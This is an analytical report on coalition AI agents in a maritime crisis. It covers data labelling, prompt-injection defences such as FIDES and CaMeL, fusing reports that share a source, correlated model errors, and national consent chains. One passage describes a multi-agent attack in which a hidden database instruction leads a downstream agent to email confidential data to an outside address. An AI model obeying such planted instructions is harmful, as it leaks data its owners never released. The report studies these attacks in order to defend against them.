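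The same command's AI FELIX tool reads incoming correspondence, records its author, classification and subject, and forwards it to the right team. The command reports that the tool cuts processing time by 80% and tags documents better than humans do, but gives no error rate. Tagging errors in an internal mailroom are usually a nuisance, but if a guard relied on such tags, an error could send a secret to the wrong country.

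Questions need labels, just as answers do. If C asks A's agent about every vessel that has passed one particular buoy since March, A learns what C is worried about and perhaps what C failed to see for itself. An orchestrator that forwards the question to all the national agents reveals this to the other nations too. C should therefore be able to restrict who receives a question, even if that means fewer replies.

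### Tracking labels inside AI agents

Several research groups have built agents that carry labels along with the data they process. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or email and the agent obeys it. For example, an attacker might instruct the orchestrator to copy A's report into its next message to C. The labels therefore usually record who may read a piece of data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

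FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. Each tool, such as a program that fetches reports, attaches a label to what it returns.
2. If reading the result would tighten the label on the agent's working text, FIDES stores the result under a name and shows the model only the name.
3. The model can pass the named item to another tool without reading it. It can also put a question about the item to a second, isolated model that has no tools of its own.
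4. Before any tool runs, a policy check compares the labels with the action. It allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

In the cable example, the model could refer to A's report by name and send it to B. The policy check would block any message to C that contained the report, regardless of the model's output or any hidden instruction. The protection is therefore deterministic and does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

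Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks and 36 attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents, using GPT-4o, completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
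|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks in three of the four areas, and it did better with a stronger model. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones would probably lose less. But the results are weaker evidence about protecting secrets than about resisting attacks, because in these tests FIDES hid data from the model only when the source was untrusted, never because the data was confidential. The tested version also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, since few of the tasks needed it. A coalition would rely heavily on both that restriction and the hiding of confidential data.

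CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates the work more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, without access to tools, processes the data, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks and kept task performance comparable. It also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text for the median task. On a patrol ship with a small computer, the extra processing could use up part of the time available for a decision.

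Both designs protect a single agent, but a coalition has several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the protection survives when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. The researchers asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both ignored the instruction, as designed. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

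The proposed remedy gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that carries a record of its origin. In benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with the two channels. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, and a capable adversary would look for the few that work. For the cable, A, B and C therefore need a common message format that keeps labels attached between agents, even if each state is satisfied with its own agent's security.

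Even with a common format, coalition members would still have to trust each other's agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), like the earlier work it builds on, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy. That is reasonable inside one company, but A has no comparable assurance that B's agent preserves A's labels, because B will not let A inspect it. A signature proves that B received the report with its label attached, but not that B's agent kept the label when it wrote its own summary.

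Labels also accumulate, which is known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with groups of agents that keep every label they pick up. In one test, five agents shared tasks of 20 steps, four of which introduced sensitive data. The share of steps carrying the sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages passed through a central orchestrator than when agents exchanged results directly with the agents that needed them. The orchestrator picks up the label on each message it handles and passes it on to the other agents.

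Direct links need more supervision as a coalition grows. Three states need three links either way, but NATO's 32 members would need 496 direct links and only 32 through a central orchestrator. It therefore makes sense for B's and C's agents to exchange reports directly in a coalition of A, B and C, rather than through an orchestrator that has read A's. The simulation used no language models and only two sensitivity levels, so its percentages will not carry over to a real coalition. Its main conclusion, that rearranging the agents reduces label creep but cannot eliminate it, probably will, so someone must have the power to lower a label.

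*Sightline* (2026) automates part of that decision by estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the rest. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. An office might accept that rate, but in a coalition a miss could send C a passage based on A's secret source without A's label, and no one could recall it. Such a tool seems better suited to suggesting a lower label to A's release officer than to applying one.

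### NATO's sharing rules at the end of 2026

NATO officials describe policy as the main obstacle. On 25 November 2026, Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation told journalists that the alliance already has the technology to connect its members' systems through AI but cannot share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He called keeping secret information in a commercial cloud a major problem. He also suggested AI could help by masking sensitive details so that allies pass on only what an operation needs.

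That would automate the reduced version in the cable example, but it would also give a model the decision that originator control reserves for A. A guard that checks only labels couldn't detect insufficient masking, and a seemingly harmless detail, such as the exact minute of a detection, may identify the sensor. A could reasonably let software fill in a warning whose wording it has already approved, but it would need much more confidence in a model before letting the model choose freely what to remove from a SECRET report.

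Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reports that Dylan Browne, head of NATO's communications agency, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas in December that commercial cloud services may handle NATO RESTRICTED work but not SECRET. Browne said about 80% of administrative and operational work is RESTRICTED. NATO has also prepared standards for labelling data so that members can share it for defined purposes.

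AWS's approval for RESTRICTED work shows how allies can rely on one another's checks. Spain's national cryptographic centre assessed AWS's services against a NATO directive, and NATO then published the result to all members, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*. For SECRET work, Browne named existing policy as one of the main difficulties, explaining that many security procedures date from a time when protecting data meant fences and guards around a building, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). He announced no decision to move SECRET data and expected a mixture of commercial cloud and NATO's own servers. TecnoAndroid's *Cloud sovrano e AI* reports that NATO has also bought a version of Google's cloud, isolated from the internet, for sensitive data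 at its analysis and training centre.

Rules for sharing AI-generated intelligence have also not kept up with the technology. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May that the allies share even commercially produced data through exceptions and workarounds. In Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), he calls for new releasability rules, classification guides and contracts. He wants the rules for AI products to cover which model produced a result, what data trained the model and the confidence level of the result. Lynch also wants one common AI model for the whole alliance, which would simplify the labelling but be hard to reconcile with some states' insistence on governing their own agents.

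Browne's agency is also asking members for more data, including their forces' readiness and their own reading of events, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026). An AWS executive at the same event said that countries would keep their national secrets but could share logistics reports and positions. A's report on the anchor falls between these categories, because A can safely share the ship's position but not how it knows about the anchor.

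Moving SECRET work to a commercial cloud would give the coalition more computing power and perhaps better models, but A's release list would still prevent C's captain from reading A's report.

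## Combining national reports that disagree

Even when the labels allow the orchestrator to read every report, the reports may contradict one another. Major General Lynch gave a hypothetical example in his May 2026 speech at a Colorado conference on intelligence from satellite images and maps. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he described two allies that each train a national AI model on their own images, with their own "labeling conventions and analytical priorities", and send a NATO commander conflicting reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence, and said that no single state could solve this.

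He linked his hypothetical case to experience. *NATO's GEOINT Imperative* (Zoldi, 2026) reports him as saying that when the allies' combined intelligence for Ukraine failed, the cause was a failure of integration and almost never a lack of collection.

To choose between the two reports, the commander would need four things from each state:

| Information | What it would tell a commander about the cargo ship |
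|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from similar ships, water and weather |
| Documented assumptions | What the model counts as "dragging", for example whether a lowered anchor is enough |
| Tested error rates | How often the model misses a dragging anchor, and how often it reports one that isn't there |
| Meaning of the stated confidence | Whether "80%" is a frequency that someone has checked or only the model's raw score |

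Two models can disagree without either misreading the image if their training labels rest on different assumptions. If A's analysts labelled every ship with a lowered anchor as dragging, and B's analysts labelled only those whose anchor was moving along the seabed, the two models would give different answers about a ship whose anchor was lowered but not moving. More training on the same labels would not help. There is also little research on this problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the earlier studies it reviews changed the images given to a model, but not how people labelled them.

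### What a stated confidence means

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated detector gives a score of 0.8, it is correct about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks when a detector moves to unfamiliar conditions, and that the error can vary by region and type of object. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 10% of suspicious ships turn out to be dragging an anchor, a model that assigns every ship a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't show which ships are dragging one.

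*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Confidence fell much less, so nearly all the models became overconfident. On two sets of colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points in clear conditions. Under the same level of cloud, it grew to 44 points for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 25 points for models trained on everyday photographs.

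The models best calibrated on clear images were often not the best calibrated under cloud, and two common corrections did not solve the problem. The clouds were artificial and the models were classifying scenes, not looking for anchors, so the figures won't apply to the cable. But they show why A's agent needs separate error rates for cloud, darkness and rough seas instead of one rate per model. A may not have these separate rates. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers that introduce such models, and none reported calibration.

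Reports of 80% from two calibrated systems can reflect different strengths of evidence, because each system starts from its own assumption about how common dragging anchors are. In an invented example, one system was trained on data in which half the ships were dragging an anchor. It needs only moderate evidence to reach 80%, but in water where the true share is 10%, the same evidence supports a probability of just 31%. A system that started from 10% would need evidence nine times as strong to reach 80%. An orchestrator that averaged the two reports would be combining probabilities based on different starting assumptions.

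Reports that express probability in words are no safer to combine, because the same probability can have different labels on different scales. A probability of 85% is "highly likely" on the scale in the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, but "likely" on NATO's 2016 scale, which uses that word for anything from 60% to 90%.

### Combining the reports on the cargo ship

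Suppose an analyst receives two reports of the same threat, both with medium confidence. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, asked whether the two reports together should raise or lower the analyst's confidence, and found no clear answer. The reports are reassuring if both senders first thought the threat was serious and then had doubts, but they are a warning if both senders first dismissed it and then changed their minds.

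A likelihood ratio avoids this ambiguity because it measures how far a report should move an opinion, whatever the starting point:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{chance of this report if the anchor is dragging}}{\text{chance of this report if it is not}}$$

A ratio above 1 is evidence for dragging, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The two chances in the ratio come from tested error rates. If A's agent detects 90% of dragging anchors and raises a false alarm for 15% of other ships, its alarm has a ratio of 90 ÷ 15, or 6. To combine reports, the orchestrator converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies those odds by each report's ratio. This is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, both when the anchor is dragging and when it isn't.

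In the cable example, where all figures are invented, 10% of ships that behave like this one are dragging an anchor, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6, and B's has a ratio of 4. C's agent reports no dragging, with a ratio of 0.5. The combined odds are 1 × 6 × 4 × 0.5 to 9, or 12 to 9, a 57% probability that the ship is dragging its anchor.

Now suppose A and B both worked from the same satellite pass, which a fourth state gave them under originator control, so neither may name it. If B's report only repeats what A's agent saw, its ratio should be 1 instead of 4.

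| | A and B independent | A and B used the same pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% |
| After A's report | 40% | 40% |
| After B's report | 73% | 40% |
| After C's report | 57% | 25% |

If the orchestrator's threshold for recommending boarding is 50% (another invented figure), it will recommend boarding only because it counted the satellite pass twice. Nobody at coalition headquarters could find the mistake by reading the two reports, since both accurately describe what the agents detected.

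The true figure may lie between 25% and 57%. B's report may add evidence, because B's model could correct a mistake that A's model made in reading the image. As *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out, counting a shared source only once discards some evidence. Even so, after allowing for the overlap, B's report would need a likelihood ratio above 3 to raise the combined probability past 50%.

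The same paper gives a formula for how many independent reports a group of overlapping ones is worth. For *k* reports whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and correlated by *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the number is:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If reports have a correlation of 0.5, two are worth 1.3 independent reports, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. A coalition that adds more agents that read the same satellite images will therefore gain much less certainty than the number of sources suggests.

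### Dealing with a hidden common source

A provenance token could reveal the overlap without naming the satellite. The state that owns the satellite would generate a random number for each pass and require every report based on that pass to carry it. If the orchestrator found the same number on A's and B's reports, it would not count them as independent. The number has to be random because, if it were computed from the satellite's name and the time of the pass, C could run known names and times through the same formula until one matched. Kantor and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which each sender marks a report as new or as a further report of a known event. That works only if senders know what others have already reported.

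An attacker could forge tokens, attaching a new number to each of ten copies of one false report to make them look independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claim about the source of information changes how much weight a language model gives it, even when the claim is unauthenticated. The issuing state would therefore have to sign each token, and ordinary software would have to check the signature. Genuine tokens also leak information. After a few weeks of matching tokens, whoever runs the orchestrator could work out that A and B share a satellite and roughly when it passes.

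A token shows that two reports overlap but not by how much. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) analyzes a network in which one member receives two estimates that both already contain the same earlier ones. The member can subtract the earlier estimates if it can see them, but exact correction becomes impossible without its link to one of them. An orchestrator that has the token but not the image is in a similar position, so it has to drop B's report or guess how much to discount it.

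A trusted person could supply the missing information. *Fusing restricted information* (Jändel, Svenson and Johansson, 2017) proposes a certifier who sees the secret data and approves what leaves the system. It also shows that when a secret lies in the correlation between two databases, staff have to combine the data before filtering them. In the cable example, A and B filter first. Each removes the details of its source before sending its report, which also removes the evidence of overlap. A certifier could compare the originals and send the orchestrator only a discount, but A, B and the satellite's owner would all have to trust the same person with their secrets.

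The orchestrator could instead use a method that stays cautious when it can't measure the overlap. The best known is covariance intersection, which combines two estimates of a quantity such as the ship's position. Each estimate has a variance, a measure of its uncertainty, and the method takes a weighted average of the inverses:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{w}{v_A} + \frac{1-w}{v_B}$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent reduces the variance to 0.5, which would be unjustified if one were a copy of the other. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 1, so the second estimate adds no precision.

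For beliefs that don't follow a bell curve, *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) discusses a related method based on the geometric mean. With equal weights, the method would replace A's and B's ratios of 6 and 4 with a single ratio of 4.9, the square root of 24. After C's report, the probability would be 21%. If A and B had used separate sensors, the correct answer would be 57%, and the coalition would have left the cargo ship alone because it had allowed for an overlap that did not exist. The method also doesn't protect against overconfident inputs, since it accepts each agent's stated uncertainty.

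The remaining option is to show the disagreement. The orchestrator could report a probability of 57% if A and B used different sources and 25% if they used the same one, and add that C's own agent found no dragging. Staff would then know which fact would change the recommendation. Officials in A and B could compare their sources by telephone and report only whether they were the same, if the satellite's owner has agreed in advance to that disclosure.

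The person deciding needs longer to understand a range than a single figure, and can more easily pick the value that suits a decision already made. C's captain may also count some evidence twice. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it as a person treating an AI system's signal as independent of their own when the two overlap. If the patrol ship's radar supplied C's report, the orchestrator's estimate already includes what the captain sees on that radar.

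The multiplication is better left to ordinary code than to a language model. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* warns that a model instructed to allow for shared sources may still overcount them or discount them too much. A language model could instead read the reports and list possible overlaps for an analyst to check.

### Errors that models share

Two agents can make the same mistake even when they use different satellites. If A and B bought their image models from one supplier, both models might misread the same pattern of waves as the wake of a ship dragging its anchor. The tokens would show two separate sources, so the orchestrator would count the mistake twice.

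The largest study of such shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Set of test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
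| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face results, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than others, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. Even models from different companies could share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their designs differed. As allies replace their models with better ones, the remaining mistakes may become harder to catch by comparing models.

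Voting may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of them, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the cable example, C's report could be the correct one, so the orchestrator should not discard it just because two agents disagree with it.

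These studies used exam-style questions, and most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how image models perform when looking for anchors. But the results undermine the assumption that different brands make different mistakes. Allies would have to test that assumption on their own systems.

The orchestrator's model may also share the errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a model is more likely to adopt an outside error if the error matches an answer it was already likely to give. An orchestrator built on the same model as A's agent may therefore be the worst choice for checking A's report.

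### How people respond to the machine's answer

Coalitions usually rely on an officer to catch errors that the software misses. The officer may trust the software more than its reliability justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when it should be followed (algorithm aversion). Automation bias contributed to three allied deaths in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

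Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. After advice from the AI system, participants with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. Participants switched more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested.

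Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it also includes following good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds where the AI system's advice was wrong, they estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

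Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the trials seem to include rounds in which participants were already right and had no reason to switch.

Training may not explain the cadets' encouraging results, because the cadets did better in the practice rounds, knew more about AI and took part three years later than the comparison group. They were also students answering a survey, not officers on watch. Neither experiment presented people with conflicting reports from several machines, or with two reports that matched because they shared a hidden source. The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests giving C's captain each agent's record in similar conditions along with its percentage, if the state that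 owns the agent will release that record.

### One common model or several

If A, B and C all used the same model, "dragging" would have one definition, and the coalition would need only one set of test results. Military Times paraphrases Lynch as calling for such a model, but Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as calling for "common AI model documentation", which allies could adopt while keeping separate models.

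A common model would make the reports easier to compare but less useful as checks on one another. Agreement between three copies of one model is weak evidence that they have read an image correctly, though it may still help if each copy sees different sensor data. The model might also become overconfident in cloudy conditions in all three states at once. Some disagreements would remain, because identical models can behave differently when states give them different instructions.

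Separate models are more likely to expose an error only if their mistakes differ. Allies could test this by running all their models on the same unclassified images of merchant ships, including images taken in cloud and darkness, and recording where the models fail together. Each state would have to show its partners where its model is weak and repeat the test after every major update. In return, the coalition would learn how much to discount reports that agree, and officers could use tested error rates instead of each agent's own claims about its accuracy.

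Common documentation and a common test therefore seem a better aim than a common model. If three models' errors had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), their reports would be worth 1.36 independent ones by the formula above. Adding a fourth model with the same correlation would raise that only to 1.43. Replacing the three models with three others whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 2.14.

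## Sending decisions back through national chains of command

The orchestrator's recommendation to board the cargo ship is only a proposal. C has lent the coalition's maritime commander operational control of the patrol ship but kept the decision on boarding foreign merchant ships for itself. The recommendation must therefore pass through C's own chain of command, where several people can stop it, and C must consent before the commander can order the boarding.

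### From proposal to order

The route below is invented for the cable example, although coalition air campaigns have used most of the same posts.

1. The orchestrator sends C's national agent a proposal stating the action, the ship, the place, the deadline, the evidence that C may see and any milder alternatives.
2. A guard checks the label and lets the message into C's network.
3. C's agent compares the proposal with C's rules. It can refuse if a rule forbids the action, but it has no power to accept.
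4. The duty officer at C's naval headquarters checks that the patrol ship is available and that the proposal makes sense.
5. A legal adviser checks it against the law and C's rules of engagement.
6. C's red card holder at the coalition headquarters decides whether to veto it.
7. C's minister decides, because C's rules require this for a boarding.
8. C's headquarters sends its signed answer to the coalition commander and a copy to the patrol ship's captain. If C has consented, the commander can issue the order.

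The copy lets the captain compare the commander's order with C's consent and act only if they match. This guards against an orchestrator that has misread a reply and against forgery. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an adversary could fake a commander's voice or image to send false orders, and that coalition staff may be easier to fool because they don't know their allies' procedures well.

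C's consent does not oblige anyone to board. The commander may decide against boarding if the cargo ship changes course, and the coalition's rule still requires the captain to have a strong suspicion before boarding.

### Five possible replies

C's agent needs a small, fixed set of replies so that the orchestrator never has to interpret a vague one.

| Reply | Meaning | What the orchestrator must do |
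|---|---|---|
| Accept | C consents to this proposal, as written, until a stated time | Pass it to the commander, and ask again if the action, the ship or the evidence changes |
| Accept with conditions | C consents if, for example, the captain hails the ship twice first | Copy the conditions into the draft order, or tell the commander that the coalition can't meet them |
| Refuse | C will not do it, and gives a reason | Withdraw the task from C's ship, show the commander the reason and list what C still permits |
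| Refuse without reasons | C will not do it | Withdraw the task in the same way, without guessing the reason or asking other allies for it |
| No answer | Nobody has decided, or the answer has not arrived | Treat C as not consenting, alert the commander, try the deputy named in the register and continue with permitted actions |

Conditions are easy to lose when a decision is sent back. A language model might summarise "yes, if the captain hails the ship twice" as "yes", so C should send each condition in its own field, and ordinary software should copy that field unchanged.

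An acceptance also depends on the evidence behind it. If C accepts based on the earlier estimate of 57%, and later information about the shared satellite pass lowers the estimate to 25% (both figures are invented), the orchestrator has to request C's acceptance again.

Silence can't count as consent, because the orchestrator can't distinguish an undecided official from a broken link. If it did, an adversary could produce C's consent by jamming its radio, even though nobody in C had made the decision.

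Diplomats sometimes treat silence as agreement. Under NATO's silence procedure, a draft decision stands if no ally objects by a deadline. But each delegation has received the draft and normally has hours or days to read it. C's agent could automatically confirm receipt, which would show that the link works without revealing who is deciding, but the coalition would still know only that C has the proposal.

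Under this rule, the anchor may cut the cable while the coalition waits. A state that considers this risk too great can consent in advance.

### Sending a refused task to another ally

If C refuses, the commander may ask A or B. This is normal and legitimate in a coalition because C's refusal binds only C's forces. It becomes a problem when software automatically asks one state after another until one agrees, because the most permissive ally then sets the standard for everyone.

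Extra reviews add risk when the orchestrator can keep asking states until one approves, although they usually make a decision safer. Suppose a proposal rests on a mistake, and each state that reviews it has a 10% chance of missing the mistake (an invented figure). If the coalition asks one state, the mistake gets through 10% of the time. If the orchestrator asks up to five states in turn, and their reviews are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

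Allies can face a similar problem without an orchestrator. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes two risks when allied targeting systems are not connected. One force may hold back from a site because of the risk to civilians, while an ally's system wrongly identifies the same site as a legitimate target. Allies may also use scarce weapons on a target that one of them has already hit. The study gives no example of either. Connecting the systems would help only if allies also shared their doubts about each target.

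C could therefore mark a refusal as either "our rules do not allow this" or "we doubt the case for it". A ban in C's law has little bearing on whether B should act, but doubt about the evidence concerns every ally. If C does not say which applies, it is safer to assume doubt. Only the human commander should then be able to send the task to another state, after reviewing the evidence again. That state should be told that an ally has declined, if C allows it. The orchestrator should also keep every version of the task under one number. Otherwise it could propose "boarding", then "inspection", then "a visit", and record each as a new request.

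### Why the order arrives too late

The cargo ship will reach the cable in 40 minutes. The table shows how the proposal moves through C's chain of command during the day. All times are invented.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator combines the reports and proposes boarding | 2 | 2 |
| The guard passes the proposal into C's network | 3 | 5 |
| C's agent, duty officer, legal adviser and red card holder check it | 11 | 16 |
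| C's minister decides | 20 | 36 |
| The commander's order reaches the patrol ship | 4 | 40 |
| The patrol ship acts | 10 | 50 |

The captain would receive the order just as the anchor reached the cable. Faster AI would barely help, because the orchestrator accounts for only 2 of the 50 minutes. Asking the minister while the other checks were under way would cut the total to 39 minutes, but the minister might then have to decide without the legal adviser's opinion, and the coalition would have one minute to spare.

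Lin-Greenberg's main argument is that AI can shorten the time available for a decision, while allied governments with different interests still need time to negotiate one. AI lets an ally's sensors and command systems find targets sooner, and leaders may then have to respond before the opportunity passes. A rival's AI may also speed up its forces. Lin-Greenberg expects the strain to be worse in loose coalitions than in formal alliances such as NATO.

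The paper supports this with American exercises in which a network detected a simulated enemy ship from space, sent another sensor to identify it and used AI to choose what should attack it. The exercises are evidence that machines can shorten the targeting process, but they provide little evidence of how allies would agree. The paper also cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of people in Japan, 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey said they trusted AI. The survey is old and sampled the public, but if officers differ in a similar way, one state may ask a human analyst to confirm a report that another accepts at once.

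AI can also give allies more time. In the cable example, the anchor sets the deadline, so if A's agent detected the ship 10 minutes earlier, the coalition would have 50 minutes, just enough for C's full procedure. Time pressure is greatest when a target appears without warning or an adversary chooses the moment.

### Consent in advance

Pre-authorisation is consent given in advance for a defined action under stated conditions. If C's minister had pre-authorised the boarding, the 20 minutes for the minister's decision would not be needed, and the total would fall to 30 minutes, with 10 to spare.

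That works only by day. In the invented register entry, C's officers usually take 10 minutes to answer in daytime and 25 at night. The pre-authorised route would take 45 minutes at night, so the coalition would still be too late. C would also need more staff on its night watch, or would have to let fewer people decide.

The conditions matter more than the time saved, because the minister consents in advance to a type of case without seeing the actual case. The entry below is invented.

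| Condition | C's entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Boarding to inspect the ship and raise its anchor; no disabling fire |
| Place and period | Inside the guard zone, for 14 days |
| Type of ship | Merchant ships, except those carrying passengers |
| Evidence | Two reports of a dragging anchor from separate sources, both read by an officer of C |
| Steps beforehand | The captain has hailed the ship twice without an answer |
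| Who may use it | C's duty officer, after the legal adviser and red card holder have agreed |
| Number of uses | One; the minister must then renew it |
| Withdrawal | The minister or the red card holder may cancel it at any time before the boarding begins |
| Notice | C's headquarters tells the minister as soon as the commander issues the order |
| If a condition is in doubt | The request goes to the minister |

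The evidence condition would be the hardest to meet. C is not allowed to read A's report, and C's own agent found no dragging, so C's officers can see only one report that supports boarding. Unless A has cleared an officer from C to read its report, the request has to go to the minister. The condition would also fail if A and B had both used the same satellite pass. Referring the request in these cases is reasonable because the minister consented on the understanding that the evidence would be strong.

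The exception is limited to one use so that it doesn't become C's normal policy without anyone deciding that it should. If the first boarding finds a crew that had not noticed its anchor, the minister may want to change the terms before a second.

A pre-authorisation lets C answer faster, so the orchestrator may send C more proposals. The minister should therefore see how many proposals the orchestrator makes under the pre-authorisation, including those that C's officers turn down.

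### How many proposals people can review

One suspicious ship requires one decision from C, but a war would require far more. NATO handled 20 to 30 targets a day in its 2011 air campaign over Libya. If each review took 10 minutes (an invented figure), one officer could review 30 targets in five hours. The goal for Thales's HexaForce software is 1,000 planned target missions a day. Reviewing those would take 10,000 minutes, enough to keep seven reviewers busy around the clock. Filling those seven posts would take about 30 people working 40 hours a week.

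Seven would still be too few in practice because proposals arrive unevenly. The table uses a standard queueing model in which proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average 10 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 7 | Nearly 3 hours |
| 8 | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 2 minutes |

A nation cannot easily add ministers to handle more decisions. Even if only 1% of the 1,000 proposals needed the minister's decision, those 10 decisions would take more than three hours of the minister's day at 20 minutes each.

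Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would occupy 21 reviewers. They also cite reports of nearly 900 American and Israeli strikes in the first 12 hours of the war against Iran in February 2026, a pace they attribute to decades of collected data. Staff can review many fixed targets before a war begins, but not a vehicle or ship that appears during it.

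Tollast and colleagues conclude that if a large war brings hundreds of strikes a day, governments will have to leave most decisions to mid-level and even junior commanders, especially for unexpected targets. British ministers and officials grew used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the campaigns against terrorist groups. This was mostly manageable when staff had weeks or months to plan. One defence official told the researchers that damage now appears on social media immediately and people demand that ministers explain it. This may make ministers more cautious at a time when commanders need more freedom.

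The study treats this as a problem of habit more than of procedure, since the rules already allow delegation. It advises ministers to accept more risk or at least set more precise limits. Pre-authorisation is one way to set those limits.

The researchers also found pressure to weaken the checks. Several practitioners doubted that such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were necessary, because their enemies do not feel bound by the same rules. According to slides from Britain's Digital Targeting Web programme, which aims to link the country's sensors and weapons, legal and ethical safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards add steps, which take time even when software carries them out.

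The study relies largely on conversations with unnamed officials and published material, and it does not measure how review quality changes with speed. Four technology and defence companies, including Thales, paid for it. Its criticism of speed is more persuasive because it does little to help these sponsors sell faster systems.

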